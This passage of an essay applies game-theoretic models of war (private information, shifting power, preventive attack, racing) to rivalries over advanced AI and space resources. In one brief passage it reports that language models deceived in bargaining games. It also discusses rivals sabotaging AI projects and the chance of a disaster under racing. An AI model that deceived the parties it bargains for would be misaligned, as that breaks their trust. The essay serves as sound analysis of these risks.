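- Each party expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it and kept their secrets from it. It forms this expectation knowing its own private information but not theirs.

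With h = 0.6, for example, the devices could give a low-cost B 0.37 and a high-cost B 0.13. Either type of B gets slightly more than it would by fighting, and A averages about 0.77, compared with 0.74 from its gamble. The deal would fail if B could only state its cost without proving it, because a high-cost B would claim a low cost and take the 0.37. An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges excluded such deals because it covered only those in which nobody could gain by lying. DiGiovanni and Clifton drop that requirement because a party has to prove what it discloses.

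The theorem makes strong assumptions. All parties start with the same probabilities for what each might be hiding. Each can either prove its private information exactly or reveal nothing, and none can fake a proof. The devices can respond to one another and bind their owners, and everyone trusts the same source of random numbers. Even then, the theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because many sets of payoffs meet both conditions, including wasteful ones, and the parties still have to settle on the same one.

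DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how computer programs could do this. The simplest approach is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, but *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes such constructions as brittle. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program instead checks how the other programs behave, so their code can differ. Programs that simulate one another could loop forever. To prevent this, each program has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking, and a shared random signal makes all the copies do so at the same time. A cheat can exploit those moments, but it gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, that is about 2% of the largest payoff.

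An agent that shows a rival its code may also reveal the secrets in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies inspect each other's full code but can't act outside the box, and they report back only what their devices have decided to do and to disclose. If a copy tries to pass on anything that another agent's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Two rivals bargaining over galaxies might need to learn only the agreed border.

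DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as an ideal that no present institution or AI system could meet. An agent would have to show that the code it reveals actually governs its behaviour. If its commitments are implicit in the parameters of a neural network, an AI from another developer might be unable to read them. Each side would also want to know that its rival had not tampered with the box, and a copy that had travelled for centuries would be evidence only of what was true when it left. Access to code does not ensure honesty either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites experiments in which language models playing games of this kind both cooperated and deceived. It is a separate question whether agents would use binding commitments to make peace or to make threats.

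### Should rational rivals stay optimistic?

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that two rational sides, A and B, should not go to war merely because both expect to do well. Suppose both started from the same probabilities and have since seen different evidence. If B is willing to fight, it has probably seen something encouraging, so A should lower its estimate of its own chances. B should reason the same way about A.

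If war costs each side 0.1, it leaves the two sides 0.8 between them, while any peaceful division leaves them 1. Averaged over all the situations in which both sides would choose war, using their shared starting probabilities, at least one side must do worse than under the settlement. If both can see that they are in such a situation, that side ought to notice this and settle. Fey and Ramsay's result applies when everyone knows that war is wasteful, war happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement, and both can see it coming.

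In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reply that Fey and Ramsay neglect how beliefs lead to war, and that models of the risk-return trade-off and of costly signalling escape the objection. In their 2010 draft, they object to the assumption that one side can impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In the screening example, A demands 0.9 and a low-cost B refuses. A now knows B's cost and would settle for 0.65, but A can't impose peace, because B will fight if offered less than 0.35. And if A always improved its offer after a refusal, every B would refuse the first offer.

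Fey and Ramsay answered in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. They conclude that optimism is not a valid explanation for war. This does not affect the screening example, because both sides in it agree about the odds and private information still leads to a war.

Their original argument does count against using Slantchev's formula for mutual optimism without restriction. The formula allows the two sides any beliefs at all, but two rational agents who started from the same probabilities and then watched each other prepare to fight could not keep some of those beliefs. How far this objection applies depends largely on whether people and an AI, or two AIs with different training, would start from the same probabilities. If Goldstein is right that they may weigh evidence very differently,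 each could see the other's confidence and conclude that the other reasons badly.

### Can anyone predict wars from what nobody can see?

Erik Gartzke objected in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that a theory of this kind predicts little. If rivals can see something that affects their chances in a war, they adjust the bargain to reflect it. Only what they can't see is left to cause a war, and an outside researcher usually sees even less than they do. The outbreak of any particular war will therefore look like chance, which statisticians put in the error term of their equations.

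The screening example supports him on single cases. At h = 0.6, an observer who knows everything A knows can only put the chance of war at 40%. But the example also predicts how the danger changes with A's beliefs. When A thinks B is less than 37.5% likely to have high costs, it makes the safe offer and there is no war. Similarly, mutual optimism becomes more dangerous when an untested technology might be decisive, and researchers can often tell from outside whether a technology is untested. Historians may later read archives that were closed to the other side, and experimenters can control what each player knows in a laboratory bargaining game.

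The theory also implies that wars should end once fighting has taught the two sides what they need to know. This fits wars between states fairly well, since most are short, but it doesn't fit civil wars. According to figures from Fearon in Slantchev's lecture, 70 of the 123 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 lasted over five years, and 39 of those lasted over ten. Slantchev doubts that enemies need a decade to learn enough about each other.

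He thinks the outbreak of the Second World War fits badly too. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. By 1939 it knew more about him than it had a year earlier. His demands on Poland had convinced the British government that his aims were too large to satisfy and that he would not stop at any line they agreed on, so it chose to fight.

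## Shifting power: why a promise to share later may not be believed

Britain fought in 1939 after it had become surer of Hitler's aims. The basic model doesn't explain this, because in it a country that knows what its rival would accept always prefers to concede that much. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Powell therefore looks to promises that nobody can enforce for an explanation. If one side would break a deal after growing stronger, the other side has reason to refuse it now.

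### The condition for war

Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 today but will fall to 0.3 later, because B is growing faster. Both sides know this, and each would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting at either time. Both are also patient, so they care very little about what they get before the shift compared with what they get after it.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If it waits, B will be able to expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war and will refuse any division that gives it less. That would leave A with at most 0.4, so A does better to fight now.

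War now is worth only 0.3 to B, so it would much rather promise A half the prize permanently and keep the other half. But once B's chance of winning had risen to 0.7, it would gain 0.1 by breaking its promise, even if A then fought. B may be sincere today, but that doesn't make the promise credible, because B will have to keep it after the odds have changed.

If p′ is A's chance of winning after the shift, A fights now when

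p − c_A > p′ + c_B, or p − p′ > c_A + c_B.

The right-hand side is the width of the bargaining range. In the example, A's chance falls by 0.3, which is more than the range's width of 0.2, so they fight. If A's chance fell only to 0.45, A could get as much as 0.55 later, and peace would be possible.

Peace would not be certain, because 0.55 is the most A could hope for. Once B was strong, it might offer A only 0.35, the least A would accept. If A expects the two sides to split the gains from peace evenly, it will fight over any fall greater than 0.1. If it expects B to take all the gains, it will fight over any lasting fall. The inequality therefore gives the size of shift above which war is unavoidable unless B can be bound to its promise, but smaller shifts can also cause war.

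This could explain why some civil wars continue long after both sides have learned all they need to know about each other. A temporarily weak government may offer rebels control of their region, but it would gain by taking the region back once its army recovers. Rebels who expect this have a reason to keep fighting while the government is weak. Powell finds the same basic problem in Fearon's work on long civil wars and in models of coups and democratic transitions by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson.

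### How patience enters

In Powell's own model, the sides divide a new pie each period instead of a single prize. A pie in the next period is worth δ times as much as the same pie today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. If the whole stream of pies is worth 1, today's pie is worth 1 − δ and all the later ones together are worth δ.

B can give A all of today's pie. From the later pies it can credibly promise only what it could not get for itself by fighting, which is a share of p′ + c_B. A therefore fights if

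p − c_A > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ + c_B).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.6δ, and A fights whenever δ is greater than 5/6. If the sides are less patient, they can avoid a fight, because today's pie is worth enough to A to make up for its weaker position tomorrow.

Whether a shift in power leads to war also depends on how war does damage. Powell assumes that fighting destroys a fraction d of everything the winner would enjoy. Two very patient sides then fight when (p − p′)(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a fifth of the value, for example, they fight only if A's chance of winning would fall by more than 0.25. But if war does a fixed amount of damage, patient sides may fight over a tiny shift, because the damage is negligible compared with an endless stream of benefits.

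When the prize is very large, agents may also fight over a tiny shift in power. If each side would lose one planetary system in a war over 2 × 10²¹ stars, agents with linear values would fight if A's chance of winning were going to fall by just more than one in 10²¹. A war with a 5% risk of ruining the whole prize would be much harder to justify, since A's chance would have to fall by more than about 5.3 percentage points.

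### Paying in advance

B could try to compensate A before the shift. Suppose B hands over a share s of the prize now, in a form that it can never take back, and the two sides divide the rest later. A then ends up with at most

s + (1 − s) × 0.4,

which reaches 0.5 only if s is at least one sixth. B would keep the other half of the prize, which is still far better for it than war.

The deal works only if A cannot take the sixth of the prize and attack anyway. If A's chance of winning were still 0.6 after it received the sixth, it could fight over the rest and expect about 0.58 in total, leaving B with 0.25. B could guard against this by handing over the sixth in instalments as A's power declines. Suppose A's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in many small steps and B hands over a little at each one. The instalments still add up to a sixth, and neither side has to trust the other with more than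 one of them. Once A's chance is down to 0.5, fighting is worth no more than the 0.4 it can hold out for at the end, so B can stop. A sudden shift leaves no time for this, so it is more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size.

B also needs enough to hand over. Suppose the prize yields a steady income and both sides discount the future by 5% a year. A sixth of the total value then arrives in the first 3.6 years, so B could compensate A by giving it all the income for that long. At a discount rate of 1% this would take 18 years, and at 0.1% it would take 182.

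Almost all of the value of the reachable universe lies in the distant future. Someone who cared as much about a happy life in a billion years as about one today would gain almost nothing from having everything on Earth for a century, compared with what they could gain later. A treaty could assign A a sixth of the galaxies, but nobody has reached them yet, and a much stronger B could get there first or take them later. A would have to rely on B's promise until A held those galaxies and could keep them.

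Risk-averse agents would be easier to satisfy. Suppose each side values a share of the prize at its square root and loses 0.1 in value by fighting. A would then accept a quarter of the prize instead of fighting today, and after the shift in power B would concede up to 64% to avoid a war. So B doesn't need to give A anything in advance if it will later give A at least a quarter. But A would be so reluctant to fight after the shift that B could give it as little as 4%, so A still has to worry about how B will use its strength.

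### Sharing power as well as resources

A transfer does more good if the receiver can defend it or use it to defend everything else. In the example with linear values, A will wait if its later chance of winning is at least 0.4 and B will concede as much as it can at that point. So B might hand over enough ships, bases or factories to keep A's chance from falling below 0.4. B would then leave A half the prize because it would gain nothing by fighting for more, and A would not have to rely on B's honesty.

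Chadefaux, a political scientist, shows in a model without private information that shifts in power never lead to war if countries can negotiate over whatever determines their power. Countries do this when they set up demilitarised zones or give up weapons programmes. If a shift does lead to war, such negotiations must have been impossible or their drawbacks too great, and he argues that third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility can add to those drawbacks. For example, if B stays weak to reassure A, it may be unable to defend itself against C. The source of B's strength may also be the source of its wealth. A factory that builds probes to settle other stars can probably build weapons, so B can't easily give up the ability to make weapons and keep the ability to make probes.

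Domestic politics can cause a war even when the country as a whole would be better off at peace. In a model by Powell, a faction in power decides whether to fight, and a victory makes it more likely to stay in power. Suppose that the country would win with probability 0.6 and that war destroys a fifth of the prize. Both countries would then do better by settling than by fighting if the settlement gave this country a share between 0.48 and 0.68. But the ruling faction gets 80% of the country's share if it stays in power and only 20% if it doesn't. If its chance of staying in power is 50% in peace and 90% after a victory, it will reject any share below 0.71, which is more than the other country will concede. Its domestic opponents could prevent the war by promising it a generous share even if they took over, but it has no reason to believe them because they would have no reason to keep that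 promise once in power.

Some transfers of power are dangerous because they make it easier for the receiver to demand more. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967. Fearon found that a country facing a long series of such concessions need not fight at once to avoid them. If each small concession shifts power only slightly, the stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and each time its rival is barely willing to accept. Bargaining breaks down if a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, for instance because it includes the only mountain pass.

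In Fearon's version, where war destroys a fixed amount, a jump of any size in one side's chance of winning can cause war between patient sides. Powell considers this too pessimistic. If war destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), or 0.25 when war destroys a fifth, and he doubts that a single river or ridge often changes the chance of winning that much. B should still be careful when it strengthens A, because a transfer that suddenly raised A's chance from 0.3 to 0.6 would give B a reason to fight before making it.

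Another approach is to make power less useful in bargaining. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas 2006) studies two rivals who choose how much to arm and then settle peacefully. If they fought, each side's chance of winning would equal its share of the total arms. If they divide the prize according to those chances, each spends a quarter of the prize on arms. Because they arm equally, each receives half the prize, which leaves a quarter after subtracting the spending on arms. If they instead divide the prize equally regardless of arms, neither gains anything by arming, and each keeps the full half. Under a mixed rule that gives weight γ to the chances of winning and the rest to an equal split, each side spends γ/4 of the prize on arms. A rule that ignores power would remove much of B's motive to overtake A, but if B became strong for other reasons, it would have a motive to abandon the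 rule.

### Deterring the rise

The argument so far has assumed that neither side controls B's rise. Often B would have to choose it, for instance by starting a weapons programme, and then the threat of preventive war may deter it. Suppose the sides currently divide the prize 0.6 to 0.4. If B starts a programme that will reduce A's chance of winning to 0.3, and A sees this in time, A attacks and B can expect only 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 it already has. So if A can see everything B does, B never starts the programme and there is no war.

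This argument fails if B can hide what it is doing. A might discover a secret programme only after power has shifted, so it has to decide whether to attack on suspicion. Suppose A expects any later settlement to give it a share equal to its chance of winning. If A assigns probability u to B having a hidden programme, waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.3u and attacking is worth 0.5, so A attacks if u is above one third. At that threshold, two out of three attacks would hit a B that had no programme.

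This gets worse when each side loses less by fighting. If each lost only 0.05, A would attack once it thought there was a one-in-six chance that B had a programme, and five out of six attacks at that threshold would be mistakes. If B had no programme, it would want to prove it, but it is hard to prove that nothing is hidden anywhere in a star system. Over interstellar distances, A might also not see the first signs of a programme until after B had finished it.

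Deterrence works less well against a rise in power that B doesn't choose. An economy may grow because millions of people make separate decisions, and a scientific discovery may change the balance of power without anyone planning it. B could still agree to limit how it uses its new strength, but the original problem remains, because B might not keep the agreement.

Predictions of decline are often uncertain even when nobody hides anything. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) cites the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who said that no government expecting an inevitable war would let its enemy choose when to start it. Bismarck later grew more cautious and compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death." By the calculation above, A should wait if it thinks the shift is less than one third likely. It should also wait if it can confirm the shift later and still have time to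 act.

### Can caring about the future make war more likely?

The usual argument that patience supports cooperation comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing. If a single act of cheating ends all cooperation, the cheater gains 2 in the first round and then loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used this reasoning to explain why opposing units in the trenches of the First World War, which faced each other for long periods, sometimes cooperated.

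The repeated prisoner's dilemma assumes that a betrayed player can retaliate in the next round. A war may remove the rival for good, and then the winner keeps its gains without fear of punishment. Skaperdas argues that war tends to bring the winner rewards that compound far into the future, while an armed peace tends to preserve the status quo. Tingley lists an earlier paper by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, from 2000, among works that make a similar argument.

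A simple example shows how this works. Two equal rivals share a pie worth 1 in each period, and each has to spend 0.1 per period on arms, so an armed peace gives each of them 0.4. They can also fight once. The war destroys half of the current pie, and afterwards the winner gets every pie without having to arm. In the first period, each side expects 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15 from fighting, which is 0.25 less than it gets in peace. In each later period it expects 0.5, since it has an even chance of owning everything, and this is 0.1 more than it gets in peace. War is worthwhile for both if

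0.1 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.25,

or if δ is above about 0.71. Growth has much the same effect as patience. At a δ of 0.6 the two sides stay at peace if the pie never grows, but if the pie and the necessary arms both grow by a quarter in every period, they fight. A group that expects its economy to expand across many star systems might therefore have more reason to fight early, at least while one victory could still settle everything.

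Both sides would do even better without arms, and patient rivals might forgo them without an enforcer if each could see the other rearm and respond in time. If one side could secretly build enough weapons to win in a single strike, patience would make cheating more tempting. Whether patience helps seems to depend mainly on whether a side that has been cheated can still fight back.

President Eisenhower worried about a situation of this kind in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In a letter quoted by Powell, he told his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely could drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and asked whether "our duty to future generations did not require us to initiate war" at the best available moment. The United States didn't attack, but his question shows how concern for the distant future can become an argument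 for war. Leaders who care only about the next five years have little reason to fight over who will control other galaxies, but people or AIs who care about the next billion years have much more at stake and would have to be especially careful with arguments like Eisenhower's.

### Evidence from the laboratory and from history

Real leaders' concern for the future is hard to measure, so Tingley studied the question in a laboratory. He recruited 72 students in 2009 and paired them. One player offered to divide a resource worth $1 per period. The other could accept or choose a lottery for the whole resource, which cost each player 0.2. The player making the offer had a 30% chance of winning this lottery in the first period, which rose to 70% from the second period on. The other player was therefore about to become weaker, and could choose the lottery as a kind of preventive war.

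Half of the students played a short game, in which each period had a 30% chance of leading to another. The other half played a longer game, in which the chance was 70%. If players care only about money, the theory predicts that in the short game the rising player will offer 0.73 and the declining player will accept. In the longer game, the declining player should reject any offer, even the entire resource for the first period. That prediction depends on the possibility of many later periods, because with the same odds and costs the theory predicts no fighting if the game can last only two.

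Each student played all 11 others in the session, then played them all again. The table gives the share of first-period offers that the declining players rejected.

| Size of offer | Short game, first time | Longer game, first time | Short game, second time | Longer game, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 55% | 54% | 51% | 63% |
| At least 0.5 | 38% | 48% | 45% | 61% |
| At least 0.7 | 24% | 43% | 35% | 61% |

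Across all offers, Tingley found no difference the first time through and only weak evidence of one the second time (p = 0.08, one-sided in the predicted direction). The difference was much clearer for generous offers of at least 0.7. The second time through, the declining players rejected 61% of these in the longer game and 35% in the short game, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The players therefore responded to the future in the direction the theory predicts.

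Their play was still far from what the theory predicts. Declining players accepted nearly 40% of the offers that they should always have rejected, and in the short game they rejected many that they should have accepted. The rejection rate for generous offers in the short game even rose with experience, from 24% to 35%, although under the theory almost all of those offers should be acceptable. The average offer in the short game rose from 0.56 to 0.63 but stayed well below the predicted 0.73.

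Part of the difference between the games may also be due to the relative cost of fighting. The lottery cost 0.2 in both games, but the short game lasted about 1.4 periods on average and the longer one about 3.3. Fighting therefore cost each player 14% of the expected total in the short game and only 6% in the longer one. The theory would predict the same contrast even if the cost were 14% in both, but some players may have chosen the lottery because it was relatively cheaper in the longer game. A student who expects three periods instead of one is also only loosely comparable to a government or an AI that cares about its descendants.

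Tingley also ran the longer game with students in a game theory class. Those who had heard a lecture on repeated games made somewhat higher offers. They were also an estimated 9 percentage points more likely to reject an offer, though the margin of error ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more. He also reports that McBride and Skaperdas, working independently with a different model, found in an experiment that a longer future led to more waste.

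The theory is about the power that leaders expect a rival to have, but most historical datasets record only the power that countries actually had. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) therefore uses a statistical model to forecast countries' future power and compares the forecasts with the wars that followed. The higher a country's expected future chance of winning a war, the more likely its rival was to start one against it.

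This supports the preventive explanation more directly than a comparison of countries' present strength would. But a statistical forecast may differ from what leaders believed at the time, and a country that is about to become powerful may get into more disputes for other reasons. Also, a country that gave up a weapons programme because it feared an attack never became stronger, so in the historical record it may look like a country whose rivals had nothing to fear. Expected shifts in power may therefore have influenced many peaceful decisions that researchers cannot detect by studying wars.

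## Advanced AI as a sudden shift in power

Goldstein lists the Trans-Siberian railway, which Russia completed in 1904, and Iraq's nuclear programme among the sudden shifts in power that political scientists link to a higher risk of war. Each mattered mainly in one region. AI that could do most human work might change the balance of power everywhere within a few years, because it could speed up industry, weapons research and the design of better AI at once. A party that gained a decisive advantage in those years could dictate who settles space and on what terms, so the contest over distant galaxies might end on Earth before any probe had left.

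### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might gain such an advantage without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could simply grow until every other economy was negligible. Today an economic lead doesn't widen by itself, because two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks AI and robots that could do all human work would change this. A country could then turn output into more labour, and the labour into more output, so its growth would keep speeding up. (He notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.)

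In his illustration, a country's output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose A produces 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while B produces 40% and grows at 4%. After ten years A's share is still only 69%. After 16 years it is 93%, and about seven months later it reaches 99%. By then A's economy is nearly 200 times its original size and B's has only tripled. The formula gives infinite output a month after that, so growth would have to hit some physical limit first.

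This treats each country as a closed economy. If countries trade, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc with three quarters and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson considers this plausible, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Together with its allies, the United States already has more than half.

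A country with more than half of world output would still be ahead if trade in chips and machinery suddenly ended. No country can make everything it needs, so losing that trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. But if the leading country's economy doubled every year, it would soon recover.

Davidson takes more seriously the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is easier than discovering it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would profit from showing, say, German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there too. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable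 sales. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends its current export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying, because once AIs do all the research, no human employee will know the secrets or be able to sell them. The commenter concludes that even a small country with a head start of some years could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or embargoed it. This seems reasonable for ideas that never leave a data centre, but less convincing for robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

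As growth speeds up, followers also have to copy the leader faster to avoid falling further behind. Coefficient Giving, a funder of research and charities, compares the leading and following economies to cyclists who reach a downhill stretch, where the distance between them grows even though the time gap stays the same. A country one year behind an economy that doubles annually is half its size. If the leader's economy doubles every month, the same one-year delay makes the follower about 4,000 times smaller.

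*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models how a lead in AI can grow or fade. Two economies differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware, while imitation narrows the gap. Over thousands of simulations with different assumptions, some leads fade and others compound into extreme dominance. Reinvested profits can be enough to produce that dominance, even without AI that improves itself. Sytsma assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human labour perfectly, which favours large effects. He also finds that a follower gains much more from intervening while the gap is small, which gives it a reason to act early, when it has the least evidence that the lead will last.

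Even a temporary technological lead could have permanent results. Other countries can catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology. But if the leader has 90% of world output when people can first use the resources of the solar system, and it takes 90% of those resources, it would keep them after its technological lead has gone. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whatever a country still owned on Earth would hardly matter.

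A bloc that planned to outgrow the others would have a commitment problem of its own. If 51 equal partners out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to start. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could reassure them, and a single country has a government that can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

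### Why a rival might attack first

A country that expects to fall behind in AI faces an extreme form of the problem of shifting power. It would much prefer a guaranteed share of what AI produces to the risk of a nuclear war, but nobody could make a leader with a decisive advantage keep an earlier promise to share.

Suppose A expects to keep 0.6 of the prize in peace, but will get nothing if B's AI project succeeds. If A puts the chance of success at q, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − q). If war would do A damage equal to 0.1 of the prize, fighting is worth 0.5 to A, so it attacks if q is above one sixth. If both sides have nuclear weapons and war would do A damage equal to 0.5 of the prize, it waits unless q is above five sixths.

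Sabotage is more tempting. If it lowers A's payoff by 0.02 and has an even chance of ending the project, A gains from it once q is above about 7%. If it also brings a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, the threshold rises to about 21%, still far below what would justify a deliberate nuclear war.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a deterrence proposal on the prospect of such a sudden shift in power. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligent AI, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expects the others to stop it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

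The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds. The state must therefore know how far along its rival is. Satellites can show data centres but not the algorithms running inside them, and a developer may keep its best models private. As with a hidden weapons programme, a state may act too late or attack when there is no threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.

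*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines which conditions would tempt states to fight, either to secure the benefits of AI or to deny them to a rival. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reads their analysis as showing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Government advisers therefore face an awkward choice about whether to help politicians fully understand the technology, since those who did might be more inclined to attack. Clark still expects most people to favour telling them.

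A RAND text republished in UNDEF's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about the size and timing of a threat might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. The dangerous case is a leader who believes this month is the last chance to act and so won't wait for better evidence.

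### What nuclear weapons would still protect

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI would shift power as far as these arguments assume. Before nuclear weapons, a weak country without a strong ally could not resist a determined great power. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon argues that AI could change this only if it allowed either a strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them, and he doesn't expect it to allow either.

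A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time, with no chance to rehearse. If there were 100 targets and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the rest, it would destroy all of them only 37% of the time. Even at 99.9% per target, about one attempt in ten would leave the defender at least one weapon to retaliate with. The defender can make such a strike harder by using decoys, moving its weapons at random and disconnecting its control systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a country can smuggle a bomb in or place one on the seabed near a port.

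Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of catastrophe, and the side that cares more can win. He admits that AI might make a first strike somewhat more promising, which would lead to expensive arms racing, and that in a crisis each side might fear the other was about to strike first. He also has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks such an AI is fanciful.

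Kreps and colleagues include a reply of sorts from Karl Mueller, who argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. A government might attack because it wrongly believes its rival will soon be safe from retaliation. He also points out that an attacker may be able to deny responsibility for a cyberattack or an assassination, so the threat of retaliation deters these less than it deters an open strike.

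Fearon's argument seems strong against conquest on Earth but weaker against Davidson's scenario. Nuclear weapons protect what a country already holds. A country that wanted to stop a rival from collecting the Sun's energy would have to threaten nuclear war over resources that nobody owns yet. By the logic of the auction, the threat works only if the country making it cares more about its share of space than the rival does. A government that mainly wants to survive might let the rival go ahead. The threat would also weaken once the rival had people and factories too far away to hit.

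### Trading safety for speed

States that don't attack may still race, and a race can end in disaster for all of them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave the standard model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes disaster for everyone.

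A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing safety just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower overtakes if es is greater than Δ, so the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, with a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. With the same lead and e = 0.4, the chance is 50%.

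The table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams, depending on what they know about capabilities.

| Spread of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know neither | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Enmity never makes the race safer here. A wider spread of capability among the teams does make it safer, because skill then decides the race more often than recklessness does. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. In the third row, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' take full precautions, but five such teams would run a 60% risk.

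Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that information increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to cut precautions than one that knows nothing. A leader that learns its rival is far behind is a partial exception, because it can be careful without losing its lead.

This seems to contradict Sarah Kreps, who argues in the same collection as Fearon that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell what their rivals have. But Kreps worries that a state will misjudge its rival and start a conflict, while the race model is about accidents and leaves out attacks. Openness about capabilities could make such a conflict less likely but accidents more likely. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and expects the consequences to get worse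 as AI improves.

Later models let the rivals decide whether to race. In one from RAND, states weigh the perceived advantage of being first against the perceived risks of accelerating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

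Suppose two sides get half the prize each if both hold back. If one accelerates alone, it gets everything, unless a disaster destroys the prize. When the risk of disaster is below one half, each side gains by accelerating alone, so restraint fails. Above one half, neither side wants to break a truce, but a side that expects the other to accelerate still does better by accelerating too, since holding back would leave it with nothing. So even a large shared danger isn't enough to ensure restraint unless each side can check what the other is doing.

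Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, point out that AI is difficult to check because military and civilian systems often work in the same way, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members make military AI recognisable, for instance by using distinct hardware. This could show that a system is civilian, but a civilian economy that doubled every few months would still alarm rivals.

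A developer could also train its AI to refuse to help its own government overpower others, but rivals would want proof that the developer had done so and couldn't retrain the AI later. A government's stated aims also affect whether rivals expect an equal share. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for American AI dominance, which gives rivals little reason to expect one.

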